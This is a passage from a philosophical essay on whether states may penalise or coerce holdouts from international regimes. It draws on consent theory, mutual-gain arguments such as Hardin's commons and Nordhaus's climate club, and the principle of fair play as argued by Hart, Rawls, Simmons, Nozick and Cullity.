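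The neighbour can solve the problem by paying the polluter something between 60 and 100. Such deals become harder to arrange as the number of states grows. Twenty-three states negotiated the original world trade agreement after the Second World War. The World Trade Organization had 153 members when Guzman wrote, and the talks it had launched in 2001 showed no sign of ending in agreement. A state whose signature is essential can also hold out for a larger payment. If ten such states each demand a fifth of the total gain, their demands add up to twice that gain.

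Guzman proposes only that governments give more weight to soft law, the non-binding standards produced by international organisations and tribunals, and expect one another to comply with it. Forcing holdouts to obey would need a further argument. A Kaldor-Hicks improvement does not require the winners to compensate the losers, so members could impose the cost of 60 on the polluter and pay it nothing. Members would also have to estimate every state's gains and losses, whereas under a consent rule each state judges its own.

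Krisch worried that non-consensual rule takes control away from all but the most powerful states. Benvenisti and Downs had also criticised informal law-making as undemocratic and unequal, but in *Comment on Nico Krisch, "The Decay of Consent"* (2014), they doubt that the need for consent ever restrained powerful states much. They quote the legal scholar Joseph Weiler, who compared most states' consent to clicking "I Agree" on Microsoft's terms and conditions, because the consequences of staying out or leaving would be too serious.

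Benvenisti and Downs suspect that weak states may even gain when the pretence of consent disappears. A powerful state that can no longer point to everyone's signature has to justify its policies to its critics, and weaker states and other neglected groups may get more of a hearing. This is a hopeful guess, and a hearing does little for these groups if nobody has to act on what they say. Still, their scepticism about past consent is persuasive, and the TRIPs negotiations fit it well.

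### When a refusal might not count

Christiano tries to limit the role of state consent without discarding it. In *Climate Change and State Consent* (2015), and again in his 2016 replies to critics, he argues that states share some morally mandatory aims, which each of them must pursue and which they can achieve only by cooperating. He lists peace and security, protection from the worst human rights abuses, the avoidance of global environmental disaster, relief of severe poverty, and a decent system of trade and finance. States are not free to decline these aims in the way a person who admires the Sierra Club, an American conservation group, is free not to help it. Nearly all states have also endorsed the aims in treaties.

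A state may still reject a particular agreement about how to pursue such an aim. Its reason may be mistaken, but it must be one on which reasonable people can disagree, and the state must propose a feasible alternative. Christiano does not accept refusals based on beliefs that 97 per cent of well-informed scientists consider mistaken, such as denial of man-made climate change. Nor does he accept refusals by states that want to free ride or carry no burden, or refusals that would defeat the aim itself. A state that refuses on such grounds loses its immunity. Other states may then put pressure on it or "perhaps even" coerce it, if this is proportionate and prudent.

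Christiano's view gives free riders very little protection and honest holdouts a good deal, though how much depends on the evidence. When a science is young and its experts disagree, a government can reasonably refuse to accept a limit on a dangerous technology, even if it later turns out to be disastrously wrong. Christiano's list does not mention dangerous technologies, though some would presumably fall under peace and security.

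What members offer a holdout also affects whether its refusal is reasonable. Stilz thinks a poor country may reasonably insist on using coal to develop if it has no other source of energy, but not once richer states offer to help it build renewable power. Members may therefore have to offer financial help before they can call a holdout unreasonable.

Estlund starts from the familiar point that consent given under duress may not count. He proposes that a wrongful refusal can sometimes be void too, so that the person comes under another's authority as if he had consented. He calls this normative consent.

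In Estlund's example, a flight attendant trying to help the injured after a plane crash tells a passenger called Joe to do as she says. Joe would be wrong to refuse. If authority required his actual consent, he could escape hers simply by being despicable, which Estlund finds implausible. If she then tells Joe to fetch bandages when he correctly believes that he should look for water first, he should still do as she says unless the stakes are especially high. Estlund thinks this shows that she has real authority, because Joe could ignore mistaken advice.

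Estlund admits that some wrongful refusals still count. Even if a person is wrong to refuse to be touched, others normally still may not touch her. This matters for holdouts because coercing a state means doing something to it. Joe may have a duty to fetch the bandages, but it does not follow that the flight attendant may twist his arm until he does. Normative consent might therefore give a regime authority over a holdout without permitting the regime to coerce it.

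It is also unclear which states could play the flight attendant. Her authority comes from her training and from an emergency in which someone has to take charge. A coalition that has spent years negotiating rules with its own industries in mind has a much weaker claim to authority. In *Consent & Its Cousins*, Edmundson (2011) objects more generally that theories such as Estlund's keep too few of the virtues of ordinary consent to justify a duty to obey the state. One obvious loss is the chance to say no.

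### Who judges the refusal?

Someone has to decide whether a refusal is unreasonable or wrongful, and the states most eager to decide will be those that want to coerce and so have an interest in finding fault. A country that profits from strict patents could call a poorer country's objections unscrupulous and punish it for them. A strict consent rule avoids this danger by letting each state judge for itself.

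Christiano answers that the community of states must judge. He warns that powerful states might otherwise use such pressure in a neo-imperial way, but says he is not ready to recommend particular institutions. Stilz goes further and objects when great powers enforce even good climate rules that they wrote alone, because this makes them legislators for the world and treats other peoples as unfit to judge. She would require a qualified majority of peoples' representatives to approve the rules, perhaps with separate majorities in the Global North and the Global South. She would also require a public process to show that the refusing state's reservations were unreasonable before anyone imposed sanctions.

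A defender of these views can add that a strict consent rule also relies on a biased judge. The holdout has the final word, even though it may have the most to gain from refusing, and the people harmed by its refusal have no say. A public process would at least expose a government that has no argument to offer. Stilz cites President George H. W. Bush's 1992 remark about limits on carbon emissions, that the American way of life was "not up for negotiation". She regards this as a refusal to justify American conduct at all.

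This reply is convincing for cases as plain as that one. It is less convincing when the two sides dispute the facts, because a large majority can also be mistaken and self-interested. A holdout would have good reason to distrust a panel made up only of members, especially if those members already had the technology they wanted to deny the holdout.

### Kant on people and states

Immanuel Kant thought that people may force one another to live under a common government, but states may not force one another into a federation. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he argued that neighbours without shared laws threaten each other even if none of them has done any harm, because each acts on his own idea of what is right and has no assurance about how the others will act. He concluded that anyone may require a neighbour either to accept common laws or to move away.

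Kant held that states, unlike individuals, may not force one another under a common government, even though they too lack one and cannot move away from each other. He reasoned that a state already has a lawful constitution and has therefore outgrown other states' right to bring it under a wider one. He thought that a world republic would be more rational but that states did not want one, so he proposed a voluntary league with no power to coerce its members as a substitute.

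Kant's readers dispute whether this is consistent. Jürgen Habermas objected that a league without binding force depends on each government's goodwill, which Kant had thought an inadequate basis for peace between individuals. Pauline Kleingeld defends Kant. On her reading, states should begin with a voluntary league and move by choice towards a federation with real powers, because a forced union might destroy the lawful order that a people has already achieved. Stilz argues from Kantian premises that all peoples have a duty to set up institutions that can settle where one people's freedom ends and another's begins, because they reasonably disagree about this and none may impose its own answer. She thinks other states may coerce those that unreasonably refuse.

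Kant's reason for exempting states applies less strongly to a despotism than to a republic, though he thought even a bad legal order better than none. It also counts more strongly against invasion, which may destroy a people's constitution, than against a tariff, which leaves their courts and parliament in place. Stilz accordingly allows trade sanctions and border taxes on carbon against an unreasonable state, but no direct interference with how it governs its own territory. Sabotaging a single laboratory would fall between invasion and a tariff, since it would override the state's decision on its own soil but leave its government standing.

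## Does the gain to everyone justify compelling those who refuse?

Members who want to penalise a holdout can try to avoid the argument about consent by claiming that the penalty will make the holdout better off. People usually object to coercion because it sacrifices them for someone else's benefit, so a state that ends up with more of what it already wanted seems to have much less to complain about.

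The economist Mancur Olson and the biologist Garrett Hardin gave this argument its best-known forms in the 1960s. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which Petersen cites as the seminal work on why markets supply too few public goods, Olson argued that members of a large group will not act together merely because they share an interest, since each has reason to free ride. Getting them to act therefore requires either coercion or a reward that only contributors receive.

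Small groups can often cooperate without compulsion. David Hume made this point in 1739, as Anomaly recounts in *Public goods and government action* (2015). Two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow because each sees that the project will fail without him, but a thousand cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest. The world's states fall between these two cases.

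### Mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) imagined a pasture open to every herdsman. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from selling it, while everyone shares the damage from overgrazing. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals, until together they ruin the pasture.

Hardin did not expect appeals to conscience to stop people from overusing a commons. The only coercion he recommended was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". This included prohibitions, but also milder measures such as parking meters and taxes. People dislike paying taxes but accept compulsory ones because voluntary taxes would favour those without a conscience.

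This formula presupposes agreement, which a holdout has not given. Hardin required only a majority to agree, which may be enough inside a country whose citizens already accept majority votes. Klosko points out that Locke thought people had to consent to majority rule first, because their judgements differ and each favours himself. States have never made a general agreement to accept majority rule. If nine states vote to penalise a tenth, the coercion is mutual only among the nine.

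Hardin also defended coercion on grounds that do not depend on agreement. He thought private property, the usual remedy for an open pasture, was unjust, but added that "Injustice is preferable to total ruin." This argument is persuasive if ruin is the only alternative. A regime that nine states out of ten have joined may be far from ruin, depending on how their contributions combine.

### Ten states and one sceptic

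An invented example shows how much the argument from mutual gain can justify. Ten states could each restrain some activity. A state that does so loses 4 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1.

A state that restrains itself gives up 4 and gets back 1, so restraint leaves it 3 worse off whatever the others do. If each state follows its own interest, none restrains itself and all ten end with 0. If all ten restrain themselves, each receives 10, gives up 4 and ends with 6. But if one state then defects, it receives 9 from the others' restraint and gives up nothing, while the other nine drop to 5 each. Defecting gains it 3, so any penalty above 3 makes restraint the better choice.

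All ten states have reason to welcome such a penalty if it applies to everyone, because no state ever incurs it and each ends with 6 instead of 0. Anomaly says that coercion can count as a kind of cooperation for mutual advantage if each person whose liberty it limits sees it as the only feasible way to make everyone better off.

Now suppose one of the ten states is a sceptic that values each state's restraint at only 0.3, perhaps because it is less exposed to the danger or because its government honestly thinks the danger is small.

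| What happens | Each of the other nine ends with | The sceptic ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody restrains | 0 | 0 |
| The other nine restrain and the sceptic stays out | 5 | 2.7 |
| All ten restrain | 6 | −1 |

Under full restraint the sceptic gains 3 and gives up 4, so compelling it to join harms it by its own assessment. Making it join also takes a larger penalty than the free riders require, because joining leaves it 3.7 worse off than staying out. A penalty of 3.5 would be more than enough to make the free riders join, but the sceptic would rather accept the penalty than restrain itself. It would end with −0.8, worse than if the regime had never existed, and the other states would still not benefit from its restraint.

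Anomaly describes the same difficulty inside a country. A public park benefits most of its neighbours but is a nuisance to people with pollen allergies. He writes that when a government makes everyone pay for something that some of them consider harmful, its policy begins to look more like redistribution than mutual benefit.

The nine can afford to compensate the sceptic, because each of them gains 1 when the sceptic joins, or 9 in total. How much they owe it depends on what joining is compared with. A payment of 1 would leave the sceptic with 0, which is what it would have had if there were no regime. It would take 3.7 to leave it with the 2.7 it would have had by staying out while the others restrained themselves.

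The members can argue for the smaller payment on the ground that they are free to stop restraining themselves at any time. The sceptic's 2.7 is then a windfall to which it has no right, and they need only ensure that it is no worse off than it would have been without a regime. The sceptic can reply that it never asked for their restraint, and that they have every reason to continue without it because they still end with 5 each. It can add that forcing it to join takes away 3.7 that it would otherwise have kept.

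The two sides disagree about what the sceptic is entitled to, so calculating the gains cannot settle the question. As with Nozick's slave owner, the answer depends on the baseline, and choosing the baseline is a moral question. That choice depends partly on whether a state that benefits from others' restraint owes them a fair share in return under the duty of fair play.

The members might also claim that the sceptic is mistaken about its own interests, and Anomaly gives them some support. After a small study, later retracted, linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism, thousands of parents refused it for their children, some of whom died. He concludes that policymakers should consider what people would want if their beliefs survived critical reflection, and not only what they want now. If the members applied this to the sceptic, they would be giving it what they think it would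 want if it knew better, instead of helping it get what it wants. That reasoning is fair for the vaccine, but not for a technology whose risks experts still dispute.

### When one refusal destroys the good

The example changes if restraint protects a weakest-link good. Suppose each state receives 10 only if all ten restrain, and still loses 4 by restraining. Full restraint again leaves each state with 6. If one state defects, it ends with 0 and the other nine with −4 each. The defector cannot free ride, because its defection destroys the good for every state, including itself.

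A state that values the good this much needs no penalty to make it restrain itself if it trusts the others enough. Restraint loses it 4 for certain and gains it 10 only if all nine others restrain too, so restraint is worthwhile only if it thinks the chance of that is above 40 per cent. If each of the nine is 90 per cent likely to restrain, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them will is about 39 per cent, and a government could reasonably abandon restraint even if it had no wish to free-ride.

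States again have a reason to defect if defection brings a private prize, such as a military or commercial lead from being the only state with the forbidden technology. The good is worth 6 to each state, so if the prize is worth 8, members need a penalty above 2 to deter defection. The regime makes a tempted state worse off only if that state would have won the prize in an open race. Several governments may expect to win, even though only one can.

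With a weakest-link good, the sceptic gets 0 whether it stays out or there is no regime, so the dispute over its baseline disappears. If it values the good at 3 instead of 10, full restraint leaves it with −1, and a payment of 1 offsets that loss. But its refusal deprives the other nine of 54 in total, so it can demand far more than 1. Members have a better case for pressuring it if they have refused to pay an extortionate price than if they never offered the 1.

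### Contracts instead of coercion

In the first version of the example, states that want the good have a free-rider problem. In the weakest-link version, states that want the good but doubt one another have an assurance problem, which Schmidtz distinguished from the free-rider problem. They need a different remedy. A state that fears wasting its contribution needs a guarantee, and threatening it does not make its neighbours more reliable.

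Schmidtz proposed an assurance contract, which *Public Goods and the Justification for the State* explains with the example of an AIDS research project. A donor's pledge binds her only if other people pledge enough for the project to return more to her than she pays, so she no longer risks paying for a failed project. She may still hope to benefit from other people's pledges without making one, so Schmidtz considers adding a clause that cancels the project unless everybody signs. With that clause, a free rider in the first version of the example still gets 6 by signing but gets 0 instead of 9 by refusing, so it signs without any threat.

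Schmidtz drew three conclusions from this. If everyone wants the good, such a contract can provide it without coercion. If some people are honest holdouts and the organisers can identify them, they can require unanimity among everyone else. If the organisers know that honest holdouts exist but cannot identify them, they may need coercion, and then they have to justify using some people as means to other people's ends.

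On this account, then, coercion is necessary mainly where it is uncertain that everyone gains. This is a serious problem for the argument from mutual gain, especially among states, whose motives for refusing are hard to tell apart. In his dissertation, Schmidtz allowed that coercion may be necessary because real cases are messier than the theoretical models. He thought the same messiness made coercion harder to justify, but he did not infer that it is always wrong.

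The unanimity clause has its own weakness. If one person refuses, the organisers will want to try again without her, and *Public Goods and the Justification for the State* points out that a free rider who foresees this will pose as an honest holdout the first time. In the ten-state example, nine states gain 5 each by going ahead without the tenth, so the tenth can refuse, wait for them to do so and collect 9. Klosko also objects that in a large society nobody would notice one missing contribution, but this matters less among states, where a large country's absence is obvious.

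An improved contract might remove some of the difficulty. *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts* (Tabarrok, 1998) describes one in which an entrepreneur pays those who signed if too few others do, so that contributing is the best choice whatever other people do. To copy this, a regime would need some government or fund to put up the money, and it would have to convince everybody that there would be no second attempt.

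### Treaties that enforce themselves

The treaty version of the unanimity clause is the minimum-participation clause, which keeps a treaty from taking effect until enough states have ratified it. The Kyoto Protocol needed 55 states, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. After the United States withdrew its support in 2001, the treaty could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified it in 2004, some months after the European Union had agreed to back its entry into the World Trade Organization. The clause assured the other members that they would not be acting almost alone, but it also gave Russia bargaining power.

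Barrett argues that a treaty must be self-enforcing because no third party can effectively enforce agreements between states. States must find it in their own interest to join, to comply and to carry out any punishment the treaty threatens. He thinks keeping states in is harder than making members comply, because a state can usually give notice and leave. The worst breach members need to fear is that one of them will behave as if it had never joined, so a treaty that can deter a state from leaving should also be able to deter smaller breaches.

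The members of a self-enforcing treaty can punish a defector by withdrawing their own restraint. If they owed nobody that restraint, threatening to withdraw it is not coercion. But the threat is hard to believe, because if one of the ten states leaves, the other nine can punish it only by giving up 5 each. Barrett stresses that governments can and often do renegotiate treaties, and the nine would soon find a reason to continue their restraint.

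A smaller treaty can survive. With five members in the first version of the example, each receives 5, gives up 4 and ends with 1. If one leaves, the remaining four only break even and might as well stop. The state that left would then drop from 1 to 0, so each member has a reason to stay. A sixth state would have no reason to join, because the other five would continue without it and it would get 5 outside the treaty but only 2 inside. The treaty therefore settles at five members with 1 each and five outsiders with 5 each, for a total gain of 30, half of what full restraint would bring.

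Barrett found it depressing that cooperation is often hardest when the gains from it are largest. Only stiff penalties can then deter free riding, and they are often not credible. Governments may do better with a broad treaty that requires little of everyone than with a demanding one that few will join. A modest treaty is at least better than nothing for climate change, but it may achieve nothing for a weakest-link good if preventing the catastrophe requires a strict limit.

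Laboratory experiments show a similar pattern. In the studies that Petersen surveys, players typically contributed 40 to 60 per cent of the ideal amount at first and then less and less. They cooperated more when they could punish people who gave too little. But punishing free riders is itself a public good that people can free ride on. It cost players money, so each preferred to leave it to someone else, and they punished much less when they feared retaliation.

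### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed a penalty that countries would willingly impose. Each member of his club would keep its domestic carbon price at or above an agreed target, using a tax, tradable permits or both. Members would also put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Other economists had suggested taxing imports according to the carbon released in making them, but he thought this too complicated and too weak to make countries join. For example, coal-fired electricity causes a large part of American emissions, but the United States exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity.

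The uniform tariff avoids the problem Barrett described, because economic models suggest that a country gains from a small tariff on its imports if nobody retaliates. Nordhaus assumed that retaliation would be illegal.

He tested the idea in a model that divided the world into 15 regions, each of which joined only if joining raised its own economic welfare. He combined four target prices, from $12.50 to $100 per ton of carbon dioxide, with eleven tariffs, from zero to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, no region joined at any price. When he started the model with the original members of the Kyoto Protocol and no penalties, their coalition collapsed every time.

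At a target carbon price of $12.50 or $25, a tariff of only about 2 per cent was enough for every region to join. At $50, a tariff of 5 per cent secured more than 90 per cent of the possible gains. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a tariff of 10 per cent. The cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the target price while the penalty stays the same, so at a high enough price most countries would rather pay the penalty.

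In Nordhaus's example, the target carbon price is $25 and every rich country except the United States has joined. Without penalties, the United States would be $8.2 billion a year better off outside the club. With a 4 per cent tariff, it would be $44.1 billion better off inside. Much of that incentive has little to do with the climate. The United States would lose $15.6 billion from tariffs if it stayed out, but would gain $36.7 billion if it joined, because it could impose tariffs on the countries still outside. A holdout might fairly suspect that members who profit from a penalty will be slow to make joining easy.

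Most regions in Nordhaus's model gained from the club compared with a world without one. Under modest prices and tariffs, even regions that stayed out gained, because other countries' emission cuts were worth more to them than the tariffs cost. For those regimes the argument from mutual gain looks strong, but it measures gains against having no regime, and on that baseline the members owe the sceptic 1 rather than 3.7.

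Even compared with having no club, a region was worse off with penalties in place in 69 out of 600 cases, or about 12 per cent. The losers were mainly South Africa and a group of countries he calls Eurasia, whose economies produce a lot of carbon for their size. They had to make expensive cuts in emissions or face heavy penalties on their trade, which put them in much the same position as the sceptic facing a penalty of 3.5.

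The obvious remedy is to compensate countries that would lose by joining. Barrett thought that payments to developing countries helped make the Montreal Protocol's trade sanctions fair. Nordhaus left payments out, apart from suggesting that very poor countries might be exempt, because he worried that bargaining over payments would break up the club. If three regions share a gain of 300 equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and two regions can do the same to any new division. He may be right about the danger, but if the members cannot compensate South Africa for its losses, they cannot claim to be coercing it for its own good.

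Nordhaus called his results an extended example, not a specific treaty proposal, and warned that the club could damage the world trading system. His model also leaves out catastrophic thresholds, which he noted would raise a different set of problems. His results for low tariffs are therefore weak evidence about a technology with which one laboratory could cause a disaster. A state that expects to gain a decisive military lead is unlikely to give it up to avoid a 2 per cent tariff.

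He wanted governments to amend trade law so that the tariffs would be legal. If a holdout accepted the amendment, the penalty would fit Hardin's formula, since the holdout would have agreed to the rule that allowed it. But the World Trade Organization can amend its basic rule of equal treatment only if every member agrees. Three-quarters of the members can grant a temporary waiver, which would come closer to Hardin's majority, because every member accepted that voting procedure when it joined.

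Nordhaus also defended the tariff on the ground that a country outside the club emits more and most of the resulting damage falls on other countries. He estimated that if the United States stayed out, its extra emissions would cost the rest of the world $16 billion a year, while the United States would lose $10 billion from a 2 per cent tariff. This defence does not depend on the holdout's gain, so South Africa could not answer it by showing that the club makes it poorer.

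## Does benefiting from others' restraint create a debt that may be enforced?

A state outside a regime may still benefit from what the members achieve. In the ten-state example, the sceptic gained 2.7 from the others' restraint and gave up nothing in return. The members could argue that the sceptic owes them something, even if it never agreed to contribute and would be better off not contributing. Their claim relies on the principle of fair play, which holds that people who take the benefits of a shared effort should also bear a fair share of the burden.

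### What the principle requires

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1955), in *Are there any natural rights?*, was the first to state the principle concisely. He imagined people who run a joint enterprise under rules that limit their freedom. Those who have followed the rules when required can claim "a similar submission from those who have benefited by their submission". Officials may enforce the rules, but people owe their obedience to one another.

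John Rawls gave a fuller version in his 1964 essay *Legal Obligation and the Duty of Fair Play*. A. John Simmons, in *The Principle of Fair Play*, quotes Rawls's statement, which has five premises:

1. There is a scheme of cooperation that is just and benefits those who take part.
2. It yields its benefits only if everyone, or nearly everyone, cooperates.
3. Cooperating requires a sacrifice, or at least restricts each person's liberty.
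4. Someone who knows that the others will cooperate can share in the benefits without doing so.
5. A particular person has accepted the benefits.

Rawls concluded that a person who accepts the benefits of others' restraint has a duty to do his part. Hart had required only that the person benefit, so Rawls's principle is considerably narrower.

Simmons thinks the second premise is unnecessary. Suppose a town bans evening lawn watering to keep up the water pressure, although half the residents could water their lawns without lowering it. A resident who waters his lawn anyway harms nobody, but he still takes advantage of the neighbours who comply. If Simmons is right, Monaco cannot excuse itself from climate policy just because its emissions are too small to matter.

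However, the principle cannot help to start a regime, because a holdout owes other states nothing until they have shown restraint.

### Benefits nobody asked for

Robert Nozick attacked the principle in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with an example that Simmons reproduces in full in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979). Your 364 adult neighbours find a public-address system and decide to entertain the neighbourhood. They assign everyone, including you, one day a year to play records, read the news and tell stories. For 138 days you occasionally open a window to listen, and you enjoy some of what you hear. Nozick thought you need not take your turn when it comes, because you might have preferred to have no broadcasts and keep your day.

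In another of his examples, people thrust books into strangers' houses and then demand payment. If merely benefiting created a debt, anyone could put others in debt by choosing benefits for them. Similarly, a coalition of states could limit some activity for its own reasons, declare that the whole world had gained, and demand something in return from every holdout.

Nozick considered requiring that each person gain more from the scheme than she gives up by doing her share. He thought this would still be unfair to someone who barely gained from the broadcasts but had to give up as much time as the enthusiasts. Simmons answers that a fair share could be proportionate to the benefit rather than equal, so a lukewarm listener might owe an hour of broadcasting and an enthusiast a day and a half.

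Simmons mainly replies that Nozick's listeners receive benefits without accepting them. To accept a benefit, a person must either try to get it and succeed, or take it willingly and knowingly. Simmons gives the example of Jones, whose neighbours vote to dig a well because the piped water is polluted. Jones votes against the plan and refuses to contribute, but once the well is finished he fetches water from it every night. He has never consented to the scheme, and he could even shout his objections while filling his bucket, but he plainly owes his neighbours a share of the cost.

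A stable climate is more like the broadcasts than the well. Simmons calls a benefit "readily available" if people can easily decline it, and "open" if they can avoid it only with considerable inconvenience. He thinks people can accept open benefits only if they know that others' cooperation provides these benefits and consider them worth the burden of contributing.

Simmons tests this on two tenants in a neighbourhood where residents are expected to help with the gardening. Oscar likes weeds and hates what the neighbours are doing. Willie enjoys the tidy gardens but values his spare time more, and would rather live in an ugly neighbourhood than join in. The neighbours would call Willie a free rider. Simmons disagrees and compares him with a salesman who works in those streets eight hours a day and likes how they look. Nobody would expect the salesman to spend his weekends gardening there,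 and Simmons sees no important difference between him and Willie.

Willie is an honest holdout, and on Simmons's account he owes his neighbours nothing.

### Goods that nobody can do without

Many philosophers find this too lenient because it would exempt people from contributing to the goods that everybody needs most. Klosko argues that people can owe contributions towards some goods they have not accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* lists his three conditions: the good must be worth what the recipients contribute, it must be "presumptively beneficial" (indispensable for a satisfactory life), and the scheme must distribute benefits and burdens fairly. Nozick's broadcasts are too trivial to qualify, but national defence qualifies, and protection from a global catastrophe presumably would too.

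Simmons replied that this is a disguised theory of natural duty. If a good is so important that people must help to supply it, they would seem to have that duty whether or not they receive any of it. Members of a regime might argue from such a duty, but they would then be relying on something like Christiano's mandatory aims rather than on a debt for benefits received.

Klosko's first condition also makes the members' case harder, because an honest holdout denies what it requires, that the good is worth the holdout's share of the burden. His own objection to Schmidtz, about imposing one's estimate of a risk on others, applies here too.

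In *Moral Free Riding* (1995), Garrett Cullity tries to separate reasonable demands from predatory ones. In one example, elves repair a man's shoes overnight and leave him a bill. In another, pollution from fishing boats is damaging a lake, and all the fishermen but one agree to stop polluting and help clean it up. The holdout says he never asked for their help, and they can find another lake if they do not want to benefit him. Cullity thinks the man may refuse to pay the elves but the fisherman may not refuse to join in, although neither asked for the benefit.

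He tests a demand by asking what would happen if people treated all similar demands as binding. The elves' demand fails because if everyone had to pay for any unrequested service worth its price, commerce would become so inefficient that practically everyone would be poorer. But nobody would have much reason to complain if everyone had to make a fair sacrifice to protect a shared livelihood. The fisherman is unfair because he claims a privilege he could not grant to everyone else without ruining the lake.

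Applied to states, the test supports a regime that prevents a common disaster. It would rule out a general practice of charging other countries for one's own good behaviour, since every government refrains from many harmful acts and could charge its neighbours for each one.

Cullity's explanation fits a free rider better than it fits an honest holdout. A state that would rather have no regime is willing to let everyone do as it does, so it claims no special privilege. Cullity could still call the holdout unfair if the benefit is worth the cost, but members would have to establish independently that it is.

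### From owing to forcing

Even if a holdout owes a share, members still have to show that they may take it by force. Cullity's *The Free Rider Problem* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2025) separates the question of when free riding is wrong from the question of when a state may use coercion to pay for public goods and to punish or deter free riders.

Hart thought that having a moral right means having a moral justification for limiting someone else's freedom. Pomona College's *Hart on Natural Rights*, a set of lecture notes, explains how this could apply to a person who never agreed to anything. The cooperators have given up some of their freedom while the free rider has kept all of his, so making him follow the rules restores equality between them.

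Benefiting from others' restraint without joining the regime gives its members a reason to limit a free rider's freedom in some way, but it does not establish how far they may go. Someone who often eats at her friends' houses may owe them a dinner. If she never invites them, they may complain or stop inviting her, but they may not take food from her kitchen. A bus company, by contrast, may fine a passenger who rides without a ticket. The passenger could have found out the fare and walked instead, and she can contest the fine in court. A state that refuses to join a regime usually has no such protection. It cannot opt out of the world's climate, and the states that claim it owes them may also decide what it owes.

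The size of the debt limits what members may take. In the ten-state example, a free rider's fair share is to give up 4, and a penalty just above 3 is enough to make it restrain itself. The sceptic benefits only 30 per cent as much, so its proportionate share would be 1.2, but making it restrain itself fully would take a penalty of more than 3.7, over three times what it owes. Members could collect the 1.2 as money, but if the regime bans a dangerous technology, having the sceptic observe only 30 per cent of the ban may be useless to them.

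Some critics of the principle accept that people must repay the benefits they receive, but argue that they may choose how. A holdout might offer to pay for vaccines or fund other countries' solar power instead of following the members' rules. Such payments would be a reasonable way to settle a debt over climate policy. They would be a poor substitute for closing a laboratory that could cause a disaster, but in that case the members' real concern is the danger, which payment would not remove, rather than an unpaid debt.

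For the same reason, the principle supports financial pressure better than military force. A tariff raises money, and members could use funds from a frozen bank account to cover an unpaid contribution, but bombing a laboratory would not compensate them.

### Can a state accept a benefit?

David Lefkowitz (2011), in *The Principle of Fairness and States’ Duty to Obey International Law*, uses the principle of fair play to argue that many existing states have a moral duty to obey international law because it is law, provided that they accept its benefits. Like Simmons, he thinks that merely receiving benefits is not enough to create such a duty. But he argues that Simmons's reasons for doubting that citizens have a duty to obey their own state do not apply to relations between states.

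Simmons doubted that citizens of a large modern country see themselves as taking part in a cooperative scheme, since they tend to think of public order as something they buy from a central authority with their taxes. Governments are better placed to know that they depend on one another, because they employ diplomats and lawyers to follow what other governments do and have no world government from which to buy order. Lefkowitz suggests that this lack of a central authority, which people often regret, may be a moral advantage in some respects.

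A state can arguably take a benefit willingly and knowingly, because it acts through officials whose assessments and decisions can show what the government thinks it is gaining. Lawyers already have to attribute beliefs to states when they decide whether a practice has become customary law. Lefkowitz acknowledges, though, that being a legal person is not obviously the same as being a moral one, and that governments' motives are often obscure.

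Lefkowitz argues that a state accepts the benefits of a scheme only if it believes that it gains more from others' compliance than it loses through its own. The belief need not be true, and the government may use any baseline. This avoids the dispute about whether to compare joining with having no regime or with staying out, but it makes the debt depend on a calculation that other governments may never see.

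A government's public statements may not settle the matter either. The United States ratified the general climate convention of 1992, which suggests that it valued a stable climate. In March 2001 President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, saying that it would seriously harm the American economy and that it exempted most of the world, including China and India. If he meant what he said about the cost, his government resembled Willie. In complaining about the exemptions, he was objecting to the terms. Other governments could suspect the United States of free riding, but they could not prove it by showing that Americans benefited from European emission cuts.

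Lefkowitz's conclusion is also limited, because a duty to obey international law covers only the law that applies to a state, such as its customary duty to prevent serious harm abroad. That duty to obey does not by itself require the state to follow a treaty it has not joined.

He makes an exception for treaties whose benefits can be withheld from outsiders. A state that goes out of its way to get such benefits may have a moral obligation, though not a legal one, to follow the treaty, even if it thinks the benefits are not worth the restrictions. A holdout that obtained the members' chips or safety research through intermediaries while refusing their inspections would be in much the same position as Jones at the well. Members would have a stronger claim against it than against a state that merely benefited from a safer world.

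### When the government changes

When a state changes government, the new government acquires its own obligation, regardless of what its predecessor owed, if it knowingly goes on enjoying a good and thinks it worth the burden. If it sincerely decides that the good is not worth the burden, it stops accepting the benefit in Simmons's sense, and members could at most claim the share its predecessor failed to contribute.

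That claim is weakest if the predecessor was a dictatorship. Lefkowitz notes that a people may have other moral or prudential reasons to repay money borrowed by an illegitimate regime. South Africa's first democratic government took on the apartheid state's debts partly because it needed lenders to trust it, which does not show that the black majority had owed the money as a matter of fairness. Similarly, if a dictator knowingly relies on other countries' restraint, a penalty on his country may fall mainly on people who had no part in his decision.

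Cullity points out in *The Free Rider Problem* that climate change is a free-rider problem if we consider nations that persist through time, but not if we consider individuals. Most of today's old and rich people will die before the worst damage occurs, leaving it to the young and to poor people in the future. Members that collect an old climate debt from a state might therefore take it from citizens who received little of the original benefit. A state's debt is easier to justify when its current population is enjoying the benefits.

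### Unfair terms and earlier advantages

A holdout may also answer that the terms are unfair. Rawls held that no one owes a scheme anything unless the whole scheme is just. Simmons objects that this would release a member that had received its full share of the benefits merely because the scheme treated someone else badly. He would reduce each participant's share of the burdens in line with the benefits it receives, so unfair treatment would shrink a debt without always cancelling it. But Lefkowitz thinks that clearly unjust terms create no obligation, just as a member of the Mafia cannot owe it to his colleagues to commit murder when it is his turn.

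Cullity thinks that someone who voluntarily takes a benefit at a known price cannot complain about the price afterwards. This is a good reply to Jones but a bad one to a state that objects to its share of the cost of a stable climate, because the state had no opportunity to refuse that benefit.

Past emissions also raise doubt about whether the members have given the holdout anything. If a factory owner who has dumped waste into a river for decades halves his dumping, the villagers downstream are better off, but they owe him nothing because he had no right to dump in the first place. Similarly, a low-lying country such as Bangladesh owes rich countries nothing for emission cuts they should have made anyway. A debt could arise only from restraint beyond what they were already obliged to show.

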